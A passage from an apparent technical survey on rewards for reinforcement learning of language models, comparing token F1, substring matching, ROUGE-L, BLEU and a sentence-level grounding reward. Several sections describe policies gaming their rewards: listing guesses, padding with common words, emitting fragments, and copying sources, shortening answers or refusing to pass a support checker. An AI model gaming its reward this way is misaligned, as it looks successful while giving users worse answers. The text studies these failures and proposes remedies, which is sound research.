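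This is probably because extra words lower the score of a correct answer, as Su and colleagues also suggest. Suppose the reference is "acute kidney failure". A correct 30-word explanation that includes the phrase and repeats no words has a Jaccard similarity of 0.10, while the wrong answer "acute liver failure" has 0.50. Token F1 would also score the wrong answer higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.18. Extracting a short final answer before scoring would remove most of this problem, but the team deliberately set no format for answers.

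This experiment is poor evidence about exact match because its binary reward ignored extra words, whereas strict exact match would have rejected nearly every explanation. Its graded reward penalised extra words. The experiment shows that overlap scores suit short answers that the code can isolate, but can fail badly when a response doesn't separate the explanation from the answer.

Partial credit can match or beat all-or-nothing scoring when it comes from a model judge. Su and colleagues also used model judges and compared a yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability that the answer was correct. In mathematics, the two gave results within a point of each other. On the other subjects, the probability was better in four of six comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points, and worse in two, by 0.1 and 1.5. Unlike word overlap, this form of partial credit does not reward a wrong answer for sharing words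 with the right one.

An accurate binary verdict can also work better than a rough graded score. When Wan and colleagues replaced token F1 with the verdict of an inexpensive model judge, their agent performed substantially better across three runs. Another model from the judge's company scored the tests, which might have favoured the judge, but a judge from a different company worked about as well in training.

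### Substring matching and the ZeroSearch claim

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) switched from exact match to token F1 because they believed exact match encouraged long answers. In *ZEROSEARCH*, they train a model to search, using another language model to simulate the search engine. In preliminary experiments with exact match, they saw the policy write excessively long answers to raise the chance of including the correct one.

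Strict exact match cannot reward this behaviour, because one extra word reduces the score from 1 to 0. Substring matching can. Suppose a question asks for a year, and the model gives 1939 a 40% chance of being right, 1941 a 30% chance and 1940 a 20% chance. The average rewards are:

| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1939 1941 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
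| 1939 1941 1940 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

A reward that accepts any answer containing the reference should produce the behaviour that Sun and colleagues describe. Their paper defines exact match strictly for evaluation, but it does not define the version used as a training reward, and it gives no numbers for the preliminary runs. A substring reward labelled as exact match is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

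Measurements of answer length also count against the claim as it stands. Over the first 250 steps of the runs by Xu and colleagues, the mean answer length was 2.42 with exact match and 2.85 with token F1. Longer answers under token F1 make sense, because a correct two-word answer with one extra word loses the whole reward under exact match but only a fifth of it under token F1. As the table shows, token F1 weakens the incentive to list guesses but does not remove it.

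Substring matching also fails in other ways. If the code compares characters instead of whole words, "12" matches "112". Even with whole words, "not guilty" matches "guilty". The reward may also get worse as training continues. When Su and colleagues increased the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000 with their substring reward, accuracy on the mixed subjects fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. In mathematics it rose from 58.2% to 63.1% at 60,000 questions, then fell to 51.7%. With a trained model judge, accuracy at 100,000 questions was 35.0% on the mixed subjects and 65.0% in mathematics. An exploitable reward would produce this pattern, but Su and colleagues did not examine the answers closely enough to show that the policy was listing guesses.

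A designer who wants to accept "It was Lauren McGraw Wagner" can avoid these risks by extracting the marked final answer and applying exact match to that text alone. If substring matching is unavoidable, a strict limit on answer length leaves less room for extra guesses.

### Which conditions favour partial credit

Four conditions could decide between the two approaches, but the evidence for each is thin.

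| Condition | Favours partial credit | Favours all-or-nothing scoring | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Most groups contain no correct answer | Most groups contain right and wrong answers | Indirect |
| Model size | Small models, if they rarely succeed | Larger models, if they often succeed | Conflicting |
| Group size | Few rollouts per question | Many rollouts per question | Untested |
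| Answer form | More shared words mean a better answer | One wrong word makes the answer useless | Indirect |

Success rate is probably the most important, because it determines how often exact match gives a whole group the same score. The results at 0.8 billion parameters fit this explanation, as do the TASE results, where graded rewards helped a model that began with an average score of 11.7%. Neither experiment varied the success rate while keeping the questions and the model fixed. A simple test would be to train one model with each reward on the easy and hard halves of a dataset.

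Model size probably matters mainly because it affects the success rate, so a large model may need partial credit on very hard questions while a small one may not need it on easy questions. Xu and colleagues ran the only experiment here that trained two model sizes under both rewards, and exact match beat plain token F1 at both sizes. The gap was 0.9 points for the weaker model and 3.1 for the stronger one, but the policy's failure to answer affected both results.

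Larger groups could replace partial credit. If each rollout has a 4.5% chance of an exact match, only 5% of groups of 64 contain no exact match. Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge that a larger group may have been the better remedy in their experiment. But generating 64 rollouts takes almost 13 times as much compute as generating five, while calculating token F1 takes almost none.

When the form of the answer is clear, it should determine the choice of reward. Token F1 suits descriptive phrases and long titles, where each extra correct word usually makes the answer better. Dates, identifiers and personal names need exact match with accepted variants, or a reliable judge, because one different word can make the answer refer to something else. Most question-answering datasets mix these forms, and none of the experiments reports separately which reward worked better for each.

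Token F1 is a reasonable starting reward for a weak model trained with GRPO in small groups, provided that a missing answer gets a lower reward than a wrong one and the developers log how often the policy gives no answer. As with option questions, switching to all-or-nothing scoring once the policy often succeeds is sensible, but none of these experiments tested it.

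## What ROUGE-L measures and what it misses

A designer can list the few correct wordings of a date or a name, but not the thousands of forms a good summary can take. ROUGE-L instead measures how much of a reference text reappears, in the same order, in the model's text. Lin (2004) introduced it in *ROUGE*, along with several related scores for evaluating automatic summaries, because human evaluation was too slow. Even simple manual checks at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large summarisation evaluation, would have taken more than 3,000 hours.

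### The longest common subsequence

The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the reference is "the drug lowers blood pressure in adults" and the model writes "the drug raises blood pressure in adults", the LCS is "the drug blood pressure in adults", which has six words.

If the reference has m words and the model's text has n, Lin defines recall, precision and their weighted mean as

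$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

As with F-beta for option questions, a β above 1 favours recall. With β = 1, the score is 2 × LCS/(m + n), so the sentence about the drug scores 12/14, or 0.86.

A text of n words has up to 2ⁿ subsequences, too many to check one by one. The standard algorithm fills in a table instead. Let c(i, j) be the LCS length for the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the model's text, with c = 0 when i or j is 0. Then

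$$c(i,j) = \begin{cases} c(i-1,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{if word } i \text{ equals word } j \\ \max\big(c(i-1,\,j),\; c(i,\,j-1)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here is the table for one of Lin's examples, with the reference "police killed the gunman" in the rows and the model's text "the gunman police killed" in the columns.

| | the | gunman | police | killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **police** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
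| **killed** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **gunman** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the LCS length, 2, so the score is 0.5. Lin and Och (2004) note in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence and Skip-Bigram Statistics* that the running time is proportional to m × n. Two 500-word texts need 250,000 cells, which takes very little computation compared with generating the text.

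With β = 1, ROUGE-L is token F1 with the length of the LCS in place of the number of shared words. It never exceeds token F1, and it is lower when the shared words come in a different order. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the sentence "the gunman killed police" has a token F1 of 1 but a ROUGE-L of 0.5. However, ROUGE-L accounts for order only crudely. "The gunman police killed" contains both "police killed" and "the gunman", but the LCS can include only one of these phrases.

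ROUGE-L also ignores the distance between matching words. If the reference is A B C D E F G, the texts A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D both score 0.57, although only the first keeps the four matching words together. Lin's variant ROUGE-W gives extra weight to consecutive matches and scores them 0.57 and 0.29.

### Reversed meanings and correct paraphrases

ROUGE-L does not account for what words mean. The table shows the scores of five sentences against "the drug lowers blood pressure in adults". Stemming removes word endings before the comparison, so "lower" matches "lowers".

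| Sentence | Correct? | ROUGE-L | With stemming |
|---|---|---|---|
| the drug raises blood pressure in adults | No | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| the drug does not lower blood pressure in adults | No | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| in adults the drug lowers blood pressure | Yes | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| blood pressure falls in adults who take the drug | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| adult patients taking it had reduced hypertension | Yes | 0 | 0.14 |

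Both false sentences outscore all three correct ones. If a GRPO group contained the sentence with "raises" and the three correct sentences, the false one would get the largest advantage, +1.04. The correct ones would get +0.60, −0.05 and −1.59, so training would most strongly discourage the paraphrase that shares no words with the reference.

This problem is worse in longer texts. In a 100-word summary, one wrong word that reverses the main finding lowers the score by 0.01, while a correct rewording of ten words can lower it by 0.10. Incorrect names and numbers are typical of the errors that automatic metrics miss, according to *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024).

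### Settings that change the reward

Two programs that both report ROUGE-L can give the same text very different scores, partly because one may use recall and the other an F-score. At DUC, Lin set β so high that only recall counted, which was reasonable because the task fixed the approximate length of each summary. In training without a length limit, this would be a serious mistake, because an extra word can raise recall but never lower it.

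Stemming is optional in Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation* and off by default in Hugging Face's wrapper for that package. Stemming scores paraphrases more fairly, but it also raised the score of the negated sentence above from 0.75 to 0.88. It should be off in a reward for exact recitation, where a wrong word ending is an error.

For languages other than English, the tokeniser (the code that splits a text into units) matters most. In *ROUGE score problem*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user compared two Arabic greetings that differed only by one added word. They should have scored 0.89 but scored 0, because the default tokeniser deletes every character except the letters a to z and digits. It would also delete Chinese characters, so the reward for a Chinese answer containing a few dates in digits would depend on the dates alone.

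A replacement tokeniser for Chinese can split the text into characters or into words. Chinese has no spaces between words, so splitting it into words requires a separate program called a segmenter. LangCheck, an open-source evaluation library, uses one by default and also drops punctuation. Splitting by character gives more credit for near misses. The legal terms 有期徒刑 (imprisonment for a fixed term) and 无期徒刑 (life imprisonment) share three of their four characters, so they score 0.75 by character but 0 if the segmenter treats each term as one word. However, splitting by character is more consistent, because a segmenter may divide the same phrase differently in different sentences.

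Google's package has two versions of the score for texts with several sentences. The sentence-level version, rougeL, treats the whole text as one sequence. The summary-level version, rougeLsum, finds the longest common subsequence between each reference sentence and every sentence in the model's text, then counts the reference words that appear in any of these subsequences. If the reference is "The drug lowers blood pressure. It can cause dizziness." and the model writes the same two sentences in the opposite order, rougeL is 0.56 and rougeLsum is 1.

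The two versions of ROUGE-L can give very different scores on real data. In Lightrun's *bart-large-cnn ROUGE-L scores*, a user who tested the summarisation model BART on news articles got a ROUGE-L of 30.62 out of 100, while the published figure was 40.90. The user's ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores, which count shared single words and word pairs, almost matched the published ones. Confusing the two versions of ROUGE-L would produce this pattern, though the post does not confirm the cause. Function names do not reliably show which version is used either, since LangCheck computes rougeLsum for Chinese and labels the result "rougeL".

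In training, a policy can also change its rougeLsum reward through layout, because the package treats line breaks as sentence boundaries. If the policy put every word on its own line, it could earn credit for matching words in almost any order. Sentence-level ROUGE-L is safer unless the code splits sentences itself and ignores the policy's line breaks.

With several references, the code can take the average score or the best one. Averaging penalizes a correct answer that copies one reference but scores 0.3 against each of two others, giving it only 0.53. The best score is therefore the better choice for a reward, and it is the default in TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*. The code should compute F for each reference before taking the maximum. Lin and Och's formula instead takes the highest recall and the highest precision separately, even if they come from different references. If a 20-word answer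 contains all of a three-word reference and shares ten words in order with a 20-word reference, its separate F scores are 0.26 and 0.50. The formula combines a recall of 1 with a precision of 0.5 and returns 0.67.

### What cheap answers earn

Suppose the question is "When and why will the council close the old bridge?" and the reference answer is "The council approved a plan on Tuesday to close the old bridge for repairs until March." The source is a 200-word article that begins "On Tuesday the city council voted to close the old stone bridge for repairs, which should last until March." The article shares 14 words with the reference in the same order.

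| Answer | ROUGE-L (β = 1) | Recall only |
|---|---|---|
| The reference with "rejected" in place of "approved" | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The first sentence of the article | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| "The council approved a plan to" | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| The question | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| "the of a to the in the for a" | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| "Councillors voted to shut the ageing crossing while crews fix it. It reopens in March." | 0.19 | 0.19 |
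| The whole article | 0.13 | 0.88 |

The only answer here that paraphrases the facts scores less than half as much as a string of common words. The unfinished stock phrase could open a summary of almost any council decision. Copying the whole article scores low on F but would score very well on recall. Copying only the beginning scores well on both, especially for news, where the main facts come first. On the CNN/Daily Mail news dataset, the first three sentences of each article score about 37, compared with about 41 for BART.

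Whether padding raises a text's ROUGE-L score depends on the current score. With β = 1, adding k words that lengthen the LCS by a raises F only if a/k is greater than F/2. A text that scores 0.90 gains only if more than 45% of the added words extend the LCS. For a text that scores 0.24, the threshold is 12%, and common words such as "the" and "of" can supply much of that. Padding is therefore more likely to raise the score when the model's text has little in common with the reference, as is usual for long, free answers.

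ROUGE-L penalises repeated words very little. In *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, Ding and Soricut (2017) trained a model to write headlines using a mixture of other ROUGE scores, and it sometimes repeated words, as in "sandelin sandelin wins spanish open". Removing the extra "sandelin" raises that headline's ROUGE-L only from 0.50 to 0.53. When they penalised repeated words, the headlines became clearly better to read, but their average ROUGE-L rose by only about 0.1 points out of 100.

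### An experiment with long answers

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested low-effort answers on ELI5, a real dataset of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, with about 12 human answers per question. They built a system that took first place on the public leaderboard, then investigated what its score meant. The table gives ROUGE-L out of 100 on the validation questions, using the best match among the human answers. RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems that search Wikipedia before answering.

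| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| A human answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the others | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| The two most similar human answers, scored against each other | 26.2 |

Copying the question scored higher on ROUGE-L than both earlier systems, RAG and BART + DPR, without answering anything. On the hidden test questions, however, it scored 16.9, above RAG's 14.1 but slightly below BART + DPR's 17.4. The new system also outscored the longest human answer, but volunteers comparing the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time. The human score is probably somewhat too low, because people who post later on Reddit can read the earlier answers and may avoid repeating them. But this does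 not explain why a copied question scores only 1.2 points less than a real explanation.

Krishna and colleagues measured the effect of length by cutting their system's answers, which averaged 187 tokens, to a fixed fraction. The first half of an answer scored 23.4, almost as much as the whole, and the first tenth, about 18 tokens, still scored 17.4. Repeating that tenth until it reached the original length raised the score only to 18.2, so most of the gain from length came from new text. ROUGE-L does not measure whether that text was correct. The researchers suspect that their system's lead was partly due to its long answers. Examples from a comparable BART model averaged only 59 words.

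### Agreement with human ratings

ROUGE became popular partly because its scores agreed well with human ratings at DUC. The table gives Lin's correlations between systems' average ROUGE-L scores and their average human ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement. The ranges cover different years and numbers of references.

| Summaries | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 words, one document | 0.96–0.97 |
| 100 words, one document, 2001 | 0.83–0.86 |
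| 100 words, one document, 2002 | 0.99 |
| 100 words, several documents | 0.49–0.65 |
| 200 or 400 words, several documents | 0.81–0.88 |

These figures are weak evidence about ROUGE-L as a reward, because they compare averages over many summaries. Suppose a single summary's score has a correlation of only 0.2 with the quality of the system that wrote it, and the rest is independent noise. Averaging over 149 summaries, as in Lin's 2001 single-document data, would raise the correlation to 0.93. GRPO has to rank individual texts, without the benefit of this averaging. The human ratings were also narrow, since judges estimated only how much of one human-written summary each system's summary covered. That is close to what ROUGE-L measures and does not test for false additions.

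Matches on common words may explain some of the weaker results. In Lin's tests on 100-word summaries of several documents from 2001, removing these words raised ROUGE-1's correlation from 0.48 to 0.86. ROUGE-L's correlation stayed at 0.49. It was also unchanged in all of Lin's other tests, so the option to remove common words may not have affected ROUGE-L at all. Google's package does not offer this option.

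Later evidence is less favourable. In *Why is ROUGE so popular*, Reiter (2022) writes that he knows of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in practice, and that the few studies he has seen found no good correlation. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, a sampling setting that made the text less varied raised ROUGE-L from 22.6 to 24.4. Consistent with the higher score, volunteers found the less varied answers somewhat more relevant (41% to 30%), but they also found them much less coherent (27% to 50%).

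*References Matter* (2025) tested how much ROUGE and similar scores depend on which human summary serves as the reference. Changing the reference often moved scores more than switching between leading models did, and could change the models' ranking. In GRPO, a reference that lowers every rollout's score equally doesn't affect the update, but one that happens to share a single rollout's phrasing does.

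### Where ROUGE-L fits

ROUGE-L works best when only one wording is right, because more errors then mean a lower score. Examples include LegalOne's statute recitation, quotation and filling in a fixed template. One wrong word in a 200-word statute lowers the score by only 0.005, but GRPO enlarges such small differences. A designer may still prefer exact match where a single word can change the legal effect.

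ROUGE-L is a weaker but usable signal for tightly constrained text, such as headlines and short summaries of one document, where good versions share many names and phrases. Even for these tasks, the reward needs the F-score instead of recall, a length limit, and a separate check of names, numbers and negations. For explanations, advice and other open-ended answers, ROUGE-L mostly rewards topic, style and length.

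To check whether ROUGE-L suits a task, a designer can score correct texts by different people against each other, then score unrelated texts of the same kind against the same references. On ELI5, even the two most similar human answers scored only ten points more than an answer to a random question. When the range is this narrow, a difference of a point or two between rollouts is more likely to reflect wording than quality.

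## Training on text-overlap rewards

Training on an overlap score can turn the score's occasional mistakes into frequent ones. Researchers saw this with ROUGE years before GRPO existed.

### Early reinforcement learning on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarise CNN/Daily Mail news articles. They began with supervised training on human summaries, then used reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by taking the most probable word at every step. The update made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the other, and less probable if it scored lower. The second summary served as the baseline, as the group's average does in GRPO.

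Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-L reward produced the highest ROUGE-L score and the least readable summaries. The most common fault in these summaries was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. One summary of a Formula 1 report started well but continued "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the supervised model's summary of the same article. Adding fragments can raise the ROUGE-L score because, at a score of 0.39, only about a fifth of the added words have to extend the longest common subsequence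 for the score to go up. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

The remedy was to train on both objectives at once:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{supervised}}$$

The supervised part discourages word sequences that are improbable in a human summary, including most fragments. The KL penalty in GRPO has a similar purpose. The team set γ to 0.9984, but γ also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses, so this value does not show that the supervised part had little effect. On CNN/Daily Mail, combining the two losses lowered ROUGE-L by 2.2 points and raised readability by almost three. On New York Times articles, it lowered ROUGE-L by only 0.2 points.

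Later work reduced ROUGE's influence on the wording of summaries. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), reinforcement learning only selects sentences from the article, and another part of the system rewrites them. Raters found its summaries more relevant and more readable than those of an earlier summariser. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) added metrics to the reward that do not need a human summary. Human ratings of relevance improved significantly, especially when extra training articles resembled the test articles.

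### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, returned to overlap rewards with modern models and GRPO, and reported much better results. Their reward was BLEU, a score from machine translation. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the answer's single words, word pairs, triples and quadruples that also occur in the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

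where c is the length of the answer and r the length of the reference. The factor B penalises short answers. An answer half as long as the reference keeps only 37% of its score.

Because BLEU counts unbroken word sequences, it corrects one of ROUGE-L's mistakes in the earlier example about the drug that lowers blood pressure. BLEU gives the false sentence with "raises" 0.49 and the true sentence that moves "in adults" to the front 0.71, while ROUGE-L gave them 0.86 and 0.71. But BLEU still ranks the false sentence above the correct paraphrase "blood pressure falls in adults who take the drug", which shares no three-word sequence with the reference and so scores 0 unless the code smooths the zero counts.

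Before training, the team checked how often BLEU gives the higher score to the response a human preferred. They used 889 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and had other language models write the references.

| Scoring method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always prefer the longer response | 65.1% |
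| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | Over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

The paper gives two figures for how often a 27-billion-parameter reward model agreed with users, 75.6% and 77.6%. ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU, and averaging BLEU with a reward model worked better than using either alone.

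BLEU's results depended heavily on the references. With references from a very weak model, it did worse than a rule based only on length. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across reference models, the length gap correlated at −0.78 with agreement. A good reference therefore has to be both accurate and about as long as the answers it is compared with. These figures probably overstate how well BLEU works as a reward, because the two responses in an Arena pair usually come from different models and so differ more than rollouts from one policy.

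The team drew 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, from the supervised data of *Tulu 3*. Before training, they ran the model on every prompt, computed BLEU against the stored reference, and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. BLEU also worked as a reward with random prompts, but less well, probably because low-scoring prompts leave the most room to move toward the reference. When the reward came from a reward model, choosing low-scoring prompts made little difference.

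The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The last column gives scores for the versions that the models' own developers trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | BLEU reward | Reward model | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
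| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU came close to the reward model in all three cases and was up to 48 times faster to compute. Random rewards left the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 35.3 and lowered the smaller one to 25.8, so the gains do not come from GRPO alone. On a test of factual claims in long answers, the BLEU-trained model beat the one trained with a reward model on two datasets and tied on the third.

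The human evaluation is less clear. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers. One judged the BLEU model's answer at least as good as the reward model's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second annotator may have preferred the BLEU model's answer less often than the reward model's, which they preferred in 47.5% of pairs.

Training also changed the writing in a way that was not rewarded. The BLEU-trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. With a reward model instead of BLEU, 70.6% of responses began with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplifies weak tendencies from pretraining.

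A second test of BLEU was less favourable. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 prompts with references from GPT-4o-mini. Training with BLEU as the reward raised the model's average on five instruction benchmarks from 11.6 to 31.6, but supervised training on the same prompts raised it to 36.3, and training with a reward model raised it to 37.3. The team was promoting a rival reward and did not select prompts with low BLEU scores, which may have put BLEU at a disadvantage.

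### ROUGE-L as a reward for long answers

ROUGE-L did worse in a GRPO experiment by Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), reported in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. Yapei Chang also worked on the BLEU study. The team trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 29,500 prompts that call for long answers. Some of these prompts came from ELI5, the Reddit dataset on which copied questions had scored well.

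The team compared four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a general reward model and PrefBERT. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so synonyms can match. The general reward model has 3 billion parameters and does not use a reference. PrefBERT has only 150 million parameters, and the team trained it on 19,000 examples to predict how well an answer would rate against its reference on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for the larger policy.

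| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 4.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 8.6% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 4.6% |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 4.2% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 4.3% |
| Supervised | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 | 8.3% |

GPT-4 rated the model lower after training on ROUGE-L, while human raters put it slightly above the untrained model. There were only four human raters, all of whom co-wrote the paper. At least one of the published averages is also wrong, because PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6). Training on ROUGE-L lowered the smaller model's GPT-4 rating much more, from 3.21 to 2.62, but nobody checked that result with human raters.

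The average ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training. Noise explains this better than the weak signal Li and colleagues suggest, because GRPO enlarges tiny differences in score, and on ELI5 those differences mostly reflect wording.

Direct reports of a policy gaming ROUGE-L under GRPO are hard to find, and this experiment comes closest. The share of repeated word pairs almost doubled, and the answers became more generic. When asked to categorise three AI technologies, the model defined each of them instead. But an exploit should raise the reward by more than 0.05, and supervised training on the same references increased repetition almost as much without using ROUGE-L. The policy may instead have picked up these faults from the references.

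### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, so no single cause can be certain.

| | Chang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap reward | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
| Starting model | Little or no instruction training | Developer's instruction-tuned version |
| Prompts | Mostly writing, selected for low BLEU | Explanations, instructions and long texts, unselected |
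| References | *Tulu 3* data, about half from language models | Reddit answers, outputs of a 2022 OpenAI model, web documents |
| Effect of supervised training on the references | Better answers | Much worse answers |
| Judge | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4 |

The most informative difference between the two studies is the effect of supervised training. Training on the references improved all three models in the BLEU study but badly damaged both models in the ROUGE-L study. If a model gets worse by learning to write like the references, a reward for resembling them is unlikely to help. A designer can test for this with supervised training before any reinforcement learning, although supervised training can also fail for other reasons, such as too many passes over the data.

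The starting model probably matters for the same reason. Training on BLEU brought weak models closer to the quality of their references but left them well below the developers' own versions. The ROUGE-L experiment started from those versions, which already wrote better than many Reddit users.

The choice between BLEU and ROUGE-L probably matters less. The two metrics matched Chatbot Arena users' preferences about equally often, and a model trained on a combination of BLEU and ROUGE did about as well as one trained on BLEU alone. To settle the question, someone would have to train a separate model on each score, using the same prompts, references and starting model.

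The judges may also explain part of the gap. Language models tend to favour long answers when judging, and the ROUGE-L policy's answers were slightly shorter than the untrained model's. The trained model that GPT-4 rated highest wrote 710 words per answer, but the human raters placed it second from the bottom.

### Copying instead of writing

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most detailed record of a policy exploiting a reward used to score long answers. The models were trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. Their reward was the share of sentences in an answer that the passages supported, as judged by a language model with 7 billion parameters. Unlike ROUGE-L, this reward used no reference answer.

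A sentence copied from the passages almost always passes this check. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself failed 3.7 times as often as the ones it copied. If copied sentences pass with probability $s_c$, the model's own sentences pass with probability $s_a$, and a share ρ of the answer is copied, the expected reward is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

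Suppose 96% of copied sentences and 85% of the model's own sentences pass the checker. An answer with 40% copied sentences earns 0.89 on average, and one with only copied sentences earns 0.96. The policy can therefore raise its reward by copying more, without getting better at writing supported sentences. It can also do so by leaving out sentences that the checker might reject, or by writing sentences with too little content to be wrong, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

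The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on ASQA. All figures are percentages except the word count. Copying is the share of words that fall within passages of at least five words taken directly from the sources.

| Training | Reward | Words | Copying | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 74 | 38.8 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 14 | 72.8 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
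| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 60 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 37 | 11.8 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward to 98.9, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and lost much of their correct content. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but the policy refused more than twice as many questions and wrote more empty sentences. The copy penalty limited copying, but the policy declined almost two-thirds of the questions and so failed on everything else.

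GRPO makes the problem harder to fix because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In samples from untrained models, GRPO's update would have reinforced 75.5% of the useful sentences it affected, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

The team's remedy scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model did not copy it and the passages support it but the question alone does not. If the checker gives a probability p of support above 0.5, the credit is 1 + log₂ p, so a probability of 0.9 earns 0.85 and 0.6 earns 0.26. The code then compares each sentence with all the sentences sampled for the same question. In one of the team's examples, an answer with a copied sentence, an empty one and a useful one earned the full original reward, and plain GRPO would have reinforced all three sentences. The new method reinforced only the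 useful one.

Across five datasets, the new method reduced the share of Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences that the passages did not support from 4.7% to 2.9%. The model also copied less, refused less often and wrote slightly longer answers. Two model judges rated whole answers from the four trained models about equal to those from before training. GRPO with the KL penalty reached a higher average reward than the new method (92.7 compared with 90.6), but both judges preferred the new method's answers about 56% of the time. The new method still counts a close paraphrase as the model's own sentence, and the policy now rarely refuses, even when the passages do not contain the answer.

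Only part of this carries over to ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L would not reward a collapse to 14 words, because 14 words can score at most 0.32 against a 74-word reference, and a refusal would score even lower. It does reward copying if the source shares its wording with the reference, as the opening of a news article often does. A penalty on copying could again push the policy toward another shortcut, such as the stock phrases that ROUGE-L rewards. Logging copying, length and refusals before adding any penalty is therefore worthwhile in a ROUGE-L run too.

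### What can replace overlap

Every alternative costs something before or during training, and each has weaknesses that ROUGE-L does not.

| Reward | Preparation | Cost per rollout | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small learned scorer | References and thousands of rated answers | One pass through a small model | Formatting that the scorer favours |
| General reward model | Preference data or a published model | One pass through a large model | Very long answers |
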